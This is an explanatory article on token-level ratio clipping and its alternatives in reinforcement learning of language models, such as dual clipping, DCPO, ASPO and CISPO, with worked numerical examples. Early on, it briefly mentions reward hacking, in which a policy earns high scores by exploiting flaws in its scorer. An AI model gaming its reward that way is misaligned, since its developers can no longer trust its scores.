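# Alternatives to token-level ratio clipping in reinforcement learning of language models

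## How does token-level ratio clipping work?

In reinforcement learning of language models, token-level ratio clipping determines which tokens of a sampled response still count towards a training update after the model has diverged from the version that generated them. The rule comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, kept the rule almost unchanged. Other developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax, have since replaced it with different rules. All of these rules start from the ratio between two probabilities of the same token.

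### Rewards, the policy gradient and advantages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions, here tokens, is called a policy. Training repeats three steps: the policy generates responses to a prompt, a scorer grades them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a second neural network fitted to human preferences. Training on verifiable rewards uses a program instead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual checks: whether the final answer matches the known one, and whether generated code passes its tests. The reward is often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting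 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, without neural reward models to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer.

An optimiser cannot differentiate a pass-or-fail check, and the policy gradient removes the need to. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $R(y)$ over the responses $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes to a prompt $x$. Only the probabilities in that average depend on the parameters $\theta$. The identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns their derivative back into an average over samples:

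$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The sum runs over tokens because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes one token more probable, and the reward scales the step in that direction. The method therefore needs only samples from the current policy and a score for each.

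With rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient estimate is noisy, and wrong responses contribute nothing to it. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, which gives the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that a good baseline reduces the variance, and that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the expected gradient unchanged because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy's own samples. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in a response, and a negative one lowers it.

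PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward to come from each point in the response. For a language model this is expensive, since the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

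$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, however important that token was. If four of eight responses are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct responses get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. If only two are correct, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58, so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in magnitude. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, which is why some later recipes filter out such prompts.

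*DeepSeekMath* also provided a convenient way to compare methods, and Wang and colleagues base their survey on it. The gradient of nearly any training method for language models is a sum over tokens of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ times one number per token. We can split that number into an advantage and a weight. The advantage indicates whether the response was good or bad, and the weight depends on how much the token's probability has changed. Token clipping and its replacements differ in how they set the weight.

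### Reusing responses: the importance ratio

The formula above assumes that responses come from the current policy. A single update changes the policy, so the whole batch of responses is then, strictly, out of date. Discarding it would be wasteful because generation is slow. Lambert puts answers to hard reasoning problems at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens each, and generating them becomes the main bottleneck of training.

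Trainers therefore get several updates out of each batch. PPO makes several passes over the same data. According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), training large language models more commonly involves generating one large batch, which keeps the hardware busy, and splitting it into mini-batches, with one update for each. The paper's experiments used four mini-batches per batch. The policy that generated the batch is still unchanged when it trains on the first mini-batch, but it has been updated three times by the fourth. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common practice.

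Importance sampling corrects for the gap. Suppose that the old policy, the version that wrote the responses, chose a certain token with probability 0.01, and that the current policy would choose it with probability 0.03. In 10,000 draws from the old policy the token turns up about 100 times. The current policy would have produced it about 300 times, so each of the 100 occurrences should count three times. The factor of three is the importance ratio:

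$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the token has become more probable since the old policy generated it, and a ratio below 1 means it has become less probable. In practice, the software computes the ratio by subtracting the old log-probability from the new one and exponentiating the difference.

Multiplying each advantage by its ratio gives the objective $r_t(\theta)A_t$. Since $\nabla r_t = r_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is $r_tA_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so each token is weighted by its ratio. Nothing in this objective limits how far the policy can change. When the advantage is positive, the objective keeps growing as the ratio grows, and the gradient gets larger the further the token's probability has already risen. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), limited the change by constraining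 the average divergence between the old and new policies. The policies that satisfy this constraint form the trust region. Enforcing the constraint took computationally intensive second-order calculations, and PPO's clip was meant as a substitute that needs less computation.

### The clipped objective and its four cases

The objective that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed compares two versions of the same term and keeps the smaller:

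$$L_t(\theta)=\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The function $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$. With the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, the clip range is 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO averages the same term over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. The range need not be symmetric around 1. Zheng and colleagues ran GRPO with a range of 0.8 to 1.27 after tuning it. The original GRPO objective also has a penalty, separate from clipping, for diverging from a fixed reference model, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Many recent recipes drop this penalty. The reference model is distinct from the old policy, which changes with every batch.

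The gradient depends on which of the two versions is smaller. Inside the range they are equal, and the token gets its ordinary weight $r_t$. Outside the range there are four cases, which are easiest to understand with small numbers.

With an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which does not depend on the parameters, so its gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.5, the unclipped term is 0.5 and the clipped term is 0.8. The minimum is now the unclipped term, which depends on the parameters, so the token keeps its gradient. With an advantage of −1, the two cases are reversed. At a ratio of 0.5, the terms are −0.5 and −0.8, and the minimum is the clipped term, so the gradient is zero. At a ratio of 1.5, they are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is the unclipped term, so the token keeps its gradient.

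| Advantage | Ratio | Active term | Weight on the token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | Clipped (constant) | 0 |
| Positive | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Unclipped | $r_t$ |
| Negative | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | Unclipped | $r_t$ |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Clipped (constant) | 0 |

Of the four cases, clipping acts only in the two where a token from a good response has already become much more probable or a token from a bad response has already become much less probable. In the other two, the token's probability has moved against its advantage, and the token keeps its gradient, which works to undo the move. Schulman and colleagues describe the result as a pessimistic bound, because the objective excludes a change in the ratio that would raise its value and includes one that would lower it.

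Token-level clipping limits the weights asymmetrically, although its notation suggests a symmetric band around 1. When the advantage is positive, the weight cannot exceed $1+\varepsilon$, but Zheng and colleagues point out that when the advantage is negative, the weight is either zero or at least $1-\varepsilon$, with no upper limit.

Clipping does not keep every ratio inside the range. A token whose ratio is just inside the boundary still gets a full gradient, so a single step can push the ratio outside. Updates on other tokens can move it further, because all tokens share the same parameters. Once the ratio is outside, the objective stops pushing it outward but does not pull it back.

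In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove that the gradient of the clipped objective equals the gradient of an objective with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, where each token has its own penalty coefficient. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, is an older way to keep a policy near its predecessor. In the equivalent objective, the coefficient is zero except in the two clipped cases, where it equals $-r_tA_t$ and exactly cancels the token's gradient. The penalty is therefore a step function that switches on just past the clipping boundary. On five simulated robotics tasks, the two formulations gave indistinguishable training curves, as expected. The penalty could also take shapes other than a step, which is useful for comparing methods.

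Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds on each and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Without any clip or penalty, the average was −0.39, pulled below zero by a very low score on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. Clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.70 for $\varepsilon=0.3$. The best KL penalty scored 0.74. These policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so the result is weak evidence about language models. Even in robotics, the clip's contribution is disputed. Colletti and Holzinger cite two later studies, by Engstrom and colleagues and by Ilyas and colleagues, which attribute PPO's advantage over TRPO and its ability to stay in the trust region mostly to implementation details other than the clip.

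### Where ratios other than 1 come from

Clipping can act only on ratios that have moved away from 1, and in language-model training they do so for three reasons.

PPO's clipping was designed to handle changes in the ratio caused by repeated updates on the same batch. Each token's ratio starts at 1, and the updates raise it for most tokens in good responses and lower it for most tokens in bad ones. How far it moves depends on the learning rate and the number of updates before the trainer generates a new batch.

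Asynchronous generation adds a lag between producing a response and training on it. In a synchronous system, one very long response can leave most of the processors idle until it finishes. Many systems therefore run generation and training at the same time on separate processors, and send new parameters to the generators at intervals. The policy may be several updates further on by the time a response reaches the trainer. Wang and colleagues report that the generators in Mistral's system for its Magistral models even receive new parameters partway through a response, so its beginning and end can come from different versions of the model.

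Engine mismatch occurs even when the parameters are identical. Developers usually generate text with one piece of software, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they use different numerical routines and precision, and split the work across processors differently. Zheng and colleagues typically recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software, so the importance ratio reflects only the change in parameters. This doesn't remove the mismatch, and Lambert describes correcting it separately with a second ratio, between the two engines' probabilities, which is capped (at 2 in one open-source framework) to limit how much it can magnify a token's contribution. If the trainer uses the generation software's probabilities directly, the mismatch enters the importance ratio, and some tokens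 have ratios different from 1 before any update.

On the first update from a batch, with no lag and no mismatch, the current policy and the old policy are the same. Every ratio is therefore exactly 1, no token is clipped, and PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. The alternatives to token clipping also clip nothing at this point, though they may average over tokens differently. This was roughly the situation in GRPO's first published runs. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update after each round of generation, so the clip had no effect unless mismatch entered the ratio. Experiments that compare clipping rules need data that are at least somewhat old, and how old they are can decide the outcome.

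Model architecture also affects a token's ratio. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them, which reduces the compute needed to run a very large model. The largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token. But a small change in the parameters can send a token to different experts and so shift its ratio abruptly.

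### A running example

We can compare the rules on a four-token response with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose half of the responses in its group were correct, so its advantage is +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

In the first version, the response was correct. Several updates after the old policy wrote it, its token ratios are 1.00, 1.05, 0.95 and 3.00. The fourth token is rare, and its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.03. Token clipping gives the four tokens weights of 1.00, 1.05, 0.95 and 0. The fourth token left the clipping range when its probability passed 0.012, and after that it got no gradient from this response. Its probability could still reach 0.03 if one large step overshot the boundary or if updates on other tokens also raised it. Without clipping, its weight would be 3.00, half of the response's total of 6.00.

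In the second version, the response was wrong and the fourth token's ratio is 8.00, for example because its probability rose from 0.01 to 0.08. A token in a bad response can become more likely if it also occurs in good responses, because updates on those responses raise its probability. The other ratios are as before.

| Token | Ratio (advantage +1) | Weight | Ratio (advantage −1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
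| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Clipping does not reduce the ratio of 8.00, even though it is much further outside the range than 3.00. Because the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two (−8.00 against −1.20), so the token keeps its weight of 8.00. Multiplying the weights by the advantage gives an update that pushes the probabilities of the four tokens down with strengths 1.00, 1.05, 0.95 and 8.00. The fourth token accounts for about 73% of the total.

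## What does token-level clipping distort?

Token-level clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a common token's probability can change by a much larger absolute amount than a rare one's. In the running example, the rare fourth token lost its gradient when its probability had risen from 0.01 to 0.012. Critics object to this early cut-off, to the weights the remaining tokens receive, and to a drift that clipping may cause even when the rewards carry no information.

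### Rare tokens reach the bound first

With an upper bound of $1+\varepsilon$, the probability of a token in a good response can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ times its old value before the token's gradient becomes zero. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with an old probability of 0.01 can gain 0.002, and a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1. The upper bound never applies to tokens whose old probability is above about 0.83, because they would need a probability above 1 to reach it. A token at 0.9, for example, would have to reach 1.08.

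Rare tokens also reach their bound sooner. If the other logits (the raw scores from which a language model computes probabilities) stay fixed, raising a token's probability by 20% takes a logit increase of about 0.18 from 0.01 to 0.012, 0.41 from 0.5 to 0.6, and 1.79 from 0.8 to 0.96. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so a step taken directly on the logits would move the logit of the token at 0.01 almost five times as far as that of the token at 0.8.

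MiniMax (2025) ran into this problem while developing its M1 reasoning model. GRPO failed to bring out long chains of reasoning when applied directly to a base model, and controlled comparisons pointed to clipping as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark places where reasoning branches or returns to an earlier step. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios tended to jump at the first update, and clipping then excluded them from later updates on the same batch. Because MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, clipping could exclude such a word from nearly all of them.

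MiniMax gives no clipping rates for these tokens. It reports that the effect was especially pronounced in its model, which combines two kinds of attention mechanism, so the effect may be weaker in other models. This finding led MiniMax to develop CISPO as a replacement for token clipping.

Clipping removes a small share of tokens, usually below 1% in GRPO training according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). In a response of 4,096 tokens, 1% is about 41 tokens. Losing them would hardly matter if they were scattered punctuation marks, but it could if they were words that start a check of earlier work.

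### Wider bounds and variable bounds

The simplest fix is to raise the upper clipping bound. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO by Yu and colleagues, does this with a change called Clip-Higher. The change is meant to slow the loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same response every time, so GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from.

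*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper clipping bound lowers entropy and the lower bound raises it. The experiments used true rewards on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and random rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter one, with three random seeds per setting. A plausible mechanism is that the upper bound limits how much the policy can raise the probability of rare tokens in good responses, while the lower bound stops it from suppressing the tokens of bad responses any further, which keeps alternatives available.

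MiniMax found the raised bound less effective in its own set-up with 16 rounds of updates, possibly because a small increase gives rare tokens little extra room. With the bound of 1.27 that Zheng and colleagues used for GRPO, the token at 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.0127 instead of 0.012. Letting it reach 0.03 would require a bound of 3, which would not limit any token with an old probability above one third, because that probability cannot triple.

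Dynamic Clipping Policy Optimization (DCPO), from the Chinese company Baichuan, gives each token its own bound. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, start from the cost of importance sampling, which is extra variance. If $f$ is the quantity to be averaged and $r$ the importance ratio, weighting samples from the old policy changes the variance by

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{old}}[f\,r]-\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}[f]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f^2(r-1)\big]$$

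A token with current probability $\pi$ contributes $f^2(r-1)\pi$ to this expectation. A rare token can thus have a large ratio and still add little variance, because it seldom occurs. DCPO accordingly limits the product $(r-1)\pi$ to a range around zero, where PPO limits $r-1$ alone. Substituting $\pi=r\,\pi_{\text{old}}$ and solving the quadratic gives the upper bound:

$$r\le\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1+\frac{4\varepsilon}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}$$

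The lower bound has a similar form and never falls below 0.5. The table compares the probabilities at which a token in a good response loses its gradient, using $\varepsilon=0.2$ in the DCPO formula as an example.

| Old probability | Fixed bound 1.2 | Fixed bound 1.27 | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0127 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.127 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.635 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | Never | Never | Never |

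For the token with probability 0.01, DCPO's upper bound on the ratio is 5. The formula would allow much larger ratios for rarer tokens, so Yang and colleagues cap the bound at 10. In the running example, the fourth token of the correct response has a ratio of 3.00, so it now keeps its gradient, but it also keeps its weight of 3.00, as it would without clipping.

Yang and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 25,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. DCPO clipped roughly a tenth as many tokens as GRPO and DAPO. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), with 32 sampled answers per problem.

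| Model | GRPO | DAPO | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 32.0 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 38.9 | 39.0 |

DCPO beat GRPO on all four models, but it clearly beat DAPO on only one. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the new bounds, because DCPO also computes advantages from the rewards of earlier training steps and averages the loss differently. The large drop in clipped tokens is good evidence that the bounds do what the formula predicts, but weak evidence that training on the recovered tokens improves the model.

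### Weights inside the range

Tokens that keep their gradient can still receive questionable weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, argue that the importance ratio has a different role in GRPO than in PPO. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each action, and the ratio adjusts that estimate for the change in policy. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the ratio alone determines how the response's credit is divided among its tokens.

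They consider this weighting backwards for good responses. Suppose a token in a correct response had probability 0.9 under the old policy and has 0.1 now. The update should raise that probability, but the token's weight is only one ninth. A token that has already become 20% more probable gets a weight of 1.2. The token that has lost probability thus gets the smaller push upwards, and the policy becomes more confident in what it already prefers. In bad responses the same weights make sense, since a token that has already lost probability gets a smaller push downwards.

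Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (ASPO) replaces the ratio with its reciprocal when the advantage is positive. In the correct response of the running example, the second token's weight changes from 1.05 to about 0.95 and the third token's from 0.95 to about 1.05. The weight of the token whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 would rise from one ninth to 9, so ASPO also limits extreme values.

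Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether GRPO needs the ratios by training Qwen3-4B twice, once with the usual ratios and once with every ratio fixed at 1. The two runs reached comparable test accuracy. The standard run peaked slightly earlier and then stopped improving, while the fixed-ratio run lost entropy more slowly and drifted less into repetition. The researchers also report that ASPO outperformed GRPO-based baselines on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

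The experiment shows that the ratios were unnecessary in that set-up, where they averaged about 1.0004 over a response. It doesn't directly test the claim about lagging tokens, because fixing every weight at 1 changes the weights in good and bad responses at the same time. Weights between 0.8 and 1.2 differ by at most a factor of 1.5, so severe misallocation occurs only if some tokens in good responses have dropped well below 0.8 times their old probability.

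ASPO is also open to objection in principle because it departs from importance sampling, which prescribes a weight of one ninth for a token that the current policy would choose a ninth as often as the policy that sampled it. This correction still has a purpose when all tokens in a response share an advantage, since the basic policy gradient also gives them all the same reward and its expected value is correct. ASPO gives up some of the correction to speed up learning of tokens that lag behind, so the case for it depends on its results.

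### A drift without a signal

Training with random rewards is one way to isolate the effect of clipping. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards often did not produce such gains in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

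Without clipping, random rewards should have no consistent effect. The advantage is independent of the response and averages zero, so the expected gradient is zero too. Individual batches still move the policy, but in random directions. Clipping breaks this balance because, outside the range, it removes a token's gradient for one sign of the advantage and keeps it for the other. Shao and colleagues derive the expected gradient that remains:

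$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_t]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r_t\,\mathbf{1}(r_t<1-\varepsilon)-\nabla r_t\,\mathbf{1}(r_t>1+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is half the average absolute value of the advantage. We can check the formula on the rare token with a ratio of 3.00. Under random rewards, half of its occurrences have an advantage of +1 and a weight of 0, and the other half have an advantage of −1 and a weight of 3.00, so the average push is −1.50. Without clipping, the two halves would cancel.

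According to Shao and colleagues, the policy drifts because the remaining gradient pulls tokens back towards the old policy unevenly. A token at 0.85 would need an impossible probability of 1.02 to cross the upper bound, so nothing reverses a random rise. A token at 0.02 crosses it at 0.024 and gets pushed down again. The policy gradually concentrates on tokens it already favoured, and these small shifts can add up because the old policy is replaced with each new batch.

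One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were correct far more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90%. The same drift would not help a model without such a useful habit, which would explain the results on other model families.

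Shao and colleagues then removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, or they gave each batch only one update, either by enlarging the mini-batches or by generating smaller batches. The standard runs improved consistently over several seeds, while the runs without clipping did not improve on average. But with clipping switched off in the code, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The single-update runs were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change.

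### The dispute over the explanation

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, training data and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. The erratic unclipped runs of Shao and colleagues might explain some of the improvements, but not the declines with clipping.

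Chen and colleagues also argue that the effect is too small to matter. They derive a bound on how much clipping changes the objective, and with their training settings the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as that change. However, this compares absolute sizes, while Shao and colleagues' explanation concerns the mean. They explain that the unclipped part is large but cancels out over many batches, whereas a small effect that always acts in the same direction accumulates. The factor of 17 therefore doesn't refute their explanation, and the conflicting training runs are a more serious challenge to it.

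The two groups agree that clipping concentrates the policy. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. However, Chen and colleagues dispute that this concentration causes the gain in accuracy, because accuracy also improved in runs where entropy rose. They think clipping mainly protects against oversized updates. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply.

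The same model also improved with clipping, so gains from random rewards are not limited to Qwen. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct. They define the damage as the total advantage that correct responses lose when random rewards replace true ones. In a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct, the expected damage is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which for 16 responses is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this equals the total advantage that true rewards would have given the correct responses (before division by the standard deviation), so random rewards do not favour correct responses on average. The argument can explain why training fluctuates less in strong models, but not why they steadily improve.

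Other researchers question the gain itself. Chen and colleagues cite two such papers. Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen's mathematics models had seen MATH-500 problems before, and Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Some of the data in *Spurious Rewards* also support these doubts. Replacing the default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Most of the gain from spurious rewards also disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data had been collected.

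The dispute remains open. In June 2025, the abstract of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism to future work. The version that Shao and colleagues posted in February 2026 gives clipping bias as the explanation, as does the paper's abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Chen and colleagues published their opposing account at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

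Both groups' main experiments compare GRPO with and without clipping, but include no runs with CISPO or GSPO, which would help to separate the explanations. CISPO limits a token's weight in the same way for positive and negative advantages, so under random rewards their effects should cancel and leave no drift. If a model trained with CISPO on random rewards still gained as much as one trained with GRPO, clipping bias could not be the main cause of the gains. GSPO applies the sign-dependent rule to whole responses, so it could produce its own drift.

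## What does dual clipping fix?

Dual clipping caps the high ratios that token clipping leaves unlimited in responses with a negative advantage. In the running example, the fourth token of the wrong response had a ratio of 8.00 and accounted for about 73% of the update. Ratios can be much higher, up to the reciprocal of the token's old probability, because the new probability cannot exceed 1. A token with an old probability of 0.01 can therefore reach a ratio of 100, and one at 0.0001 can reach 10,000. A batch of millions of tokens usually contains some this unlikely.

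The gradient of such a token points in a sensible direction, because it lowers a probability that has risen in a bad response. This also lowers the ratio, so the weight does not grow with each update as an unclipped weight does in good responses. The danger is that a single step can be far too large. Trainers usually shrink an update when its overall size, the gradient norm, exceeds a threshold. But this scales every token's contribution by the same factor, so the fourth token would still account for 73%.

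### A ceiling on the ratio

Dual clipping comes from *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019). They trained an agent called Tencent Solo for one-on-one matches in Honor of Kings, a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game. Their system generated games on some machines, stored them in a memory pool and trained on samples from the pool, so the data came from many versions of the policy. Some actions had become far more probable since the agent took them. When these actions had a negative advantage, they made the variance of the updates unbounded.

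For negative advantages, the new objective adds a lower limit of $cA_t$, where $c$ is a constant above 1:

$$L_t(\theta)=\max\Big(\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\ cA_t\Big)$$

We can find its gradient by taking $A_t$ outside the brackets. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of two values, so the minimum becomes a maximum and the maximum becomes a minimum:

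$$L_t(\theta)=A_t\,\min\big(\max(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon),\,c\big)$$

Between $1-\varepsilon$ and $c$, this is simply $r_tA_t$. Outside that interval it is a constant, which has no gradient:

$$\nabla L_t=\begin{cases}r_tA_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon<r_t<c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Dual clipping leaves ordinary token clipping unchanged for positive advantages. Ye and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $c=3$. With these values, the weight of the fourth token in the wrong response falls from 8.00 to 0. The other three tokens keep their weights of 1.00, 1.05 and 0.95, so the total falls from 11.00 to 3.00.

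Tencent Solo beat five professional players in best-of-five matches and won 2,096 of 2,100 games against members of the public. These results show that an agent trained with dual clipping can play well, but not that dual clipping helped. Ye and colleagues tested the agent without several other components, such as its memory and its mechanism for choosing targets, but did not report a run without the second clip.

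### What the ceiling costs

Dual clipping introduces a new bias because it gives no downward push to the tokens whose probability rose most in bad responses. With $c=3$, a token in a bad response has a weight of 2.9 if its ratio is 2.9, but a weight of 0 if its ratio is 3.1. Capping the weight would instead give the second token a weight of 3.

Dual clipping caps the value of the objective, which is easy to confuse with the weight on the gradient. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, give the example of a token with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, and describe dual clipping as reducing its update from −5 to −3. The −5 and −3 are values of the objective. The weight on the gradient, which determines how the parameters change, goes from 5 to 0.

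Tokens in bad responses whose ratios exceed the ceiling are not pushed down, but this is often temporary. When the current policy generates a new batch, ratios return to about 1, and the token is pushed down if it still appears in bad responses. This takes longer if many older responses are waiting in a queue, since the token's ratio may exceed the ceiling in those too. Rejecting stale responses would be another way to avoid ratios this high.

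Some of the updates that dual clipping removes would have been harmful, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and so penalises the correct early steps of a failed solution. Liu and Chen argue that this makes high ratios riskier in GRPO than in PPO, whose value model can give a useful token a better advantage than the rest of its response. However, dual clipping applies equally to useful tokens and to those that caused the failure. If a token that starts a repetitive loop becomes much more probable between batches, dual clipping removes its penalty too.

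### Use in language-model training

Prime Intellect adopted the same idea as "two-sided clipping" for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Outside contributors' machines generated the responses, and a central cluster did the training. Because sending out new parameters took time, the responses came from parameters that were two training steps old. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that sudden spikes in the loss and gradient norm led to collapse, particularly in larger models, and identifies high ratios at negative advantages as a major cause.

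INTELLECT-2 caps the ratio at a constant $\delta$ when the advantage is negative, mainly to exclude ratios of a hundred or more. This gives the same gradient as dual clipping with $c=\delta$. The paper recommends setting $\delta$ above $1+\varepsilon$ so that training can still make large updates away from bad responses, and it uses $\delta=4$.

*INTELLECT-2* reports that training became significantly more stable, but does not compare runs with and without the second clip. The second clip may well have removed the sudden spikes, but it did not stop a slower decline. In the 32-billion-parameter models, gradient norms still rose gradually, and the share of clipped tokens rose with them. Entropy fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and collapse followed soon afterwards in all the test runs. The developers delayed the collapse by shrinking any update with a gradient norm above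 0.1, a much stricter limit than the common value of 1.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, use dual clipping in a method called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). RPG adds a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy, and one version includes the penalty in the advantage:

$$\hat A=R-b-\beta\log r$$

Here $b$ is a baseline and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.0001, a ratio of 8 lowers the advantage by only about 0.0002, so the penalty alone would hardly restrain such a token. RPG-Style Clip applies the dual-clipping limits to the ratio. The loss multiplies the log-probability of a response by a weight that the software treats as a constant when it computes the gradient (a stop-gradient). If the advantage is negative and the ratio is at least $c$, the software treats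 the log-probability as a constant too, so the gradient is zero, as in ordinary dual clipping.

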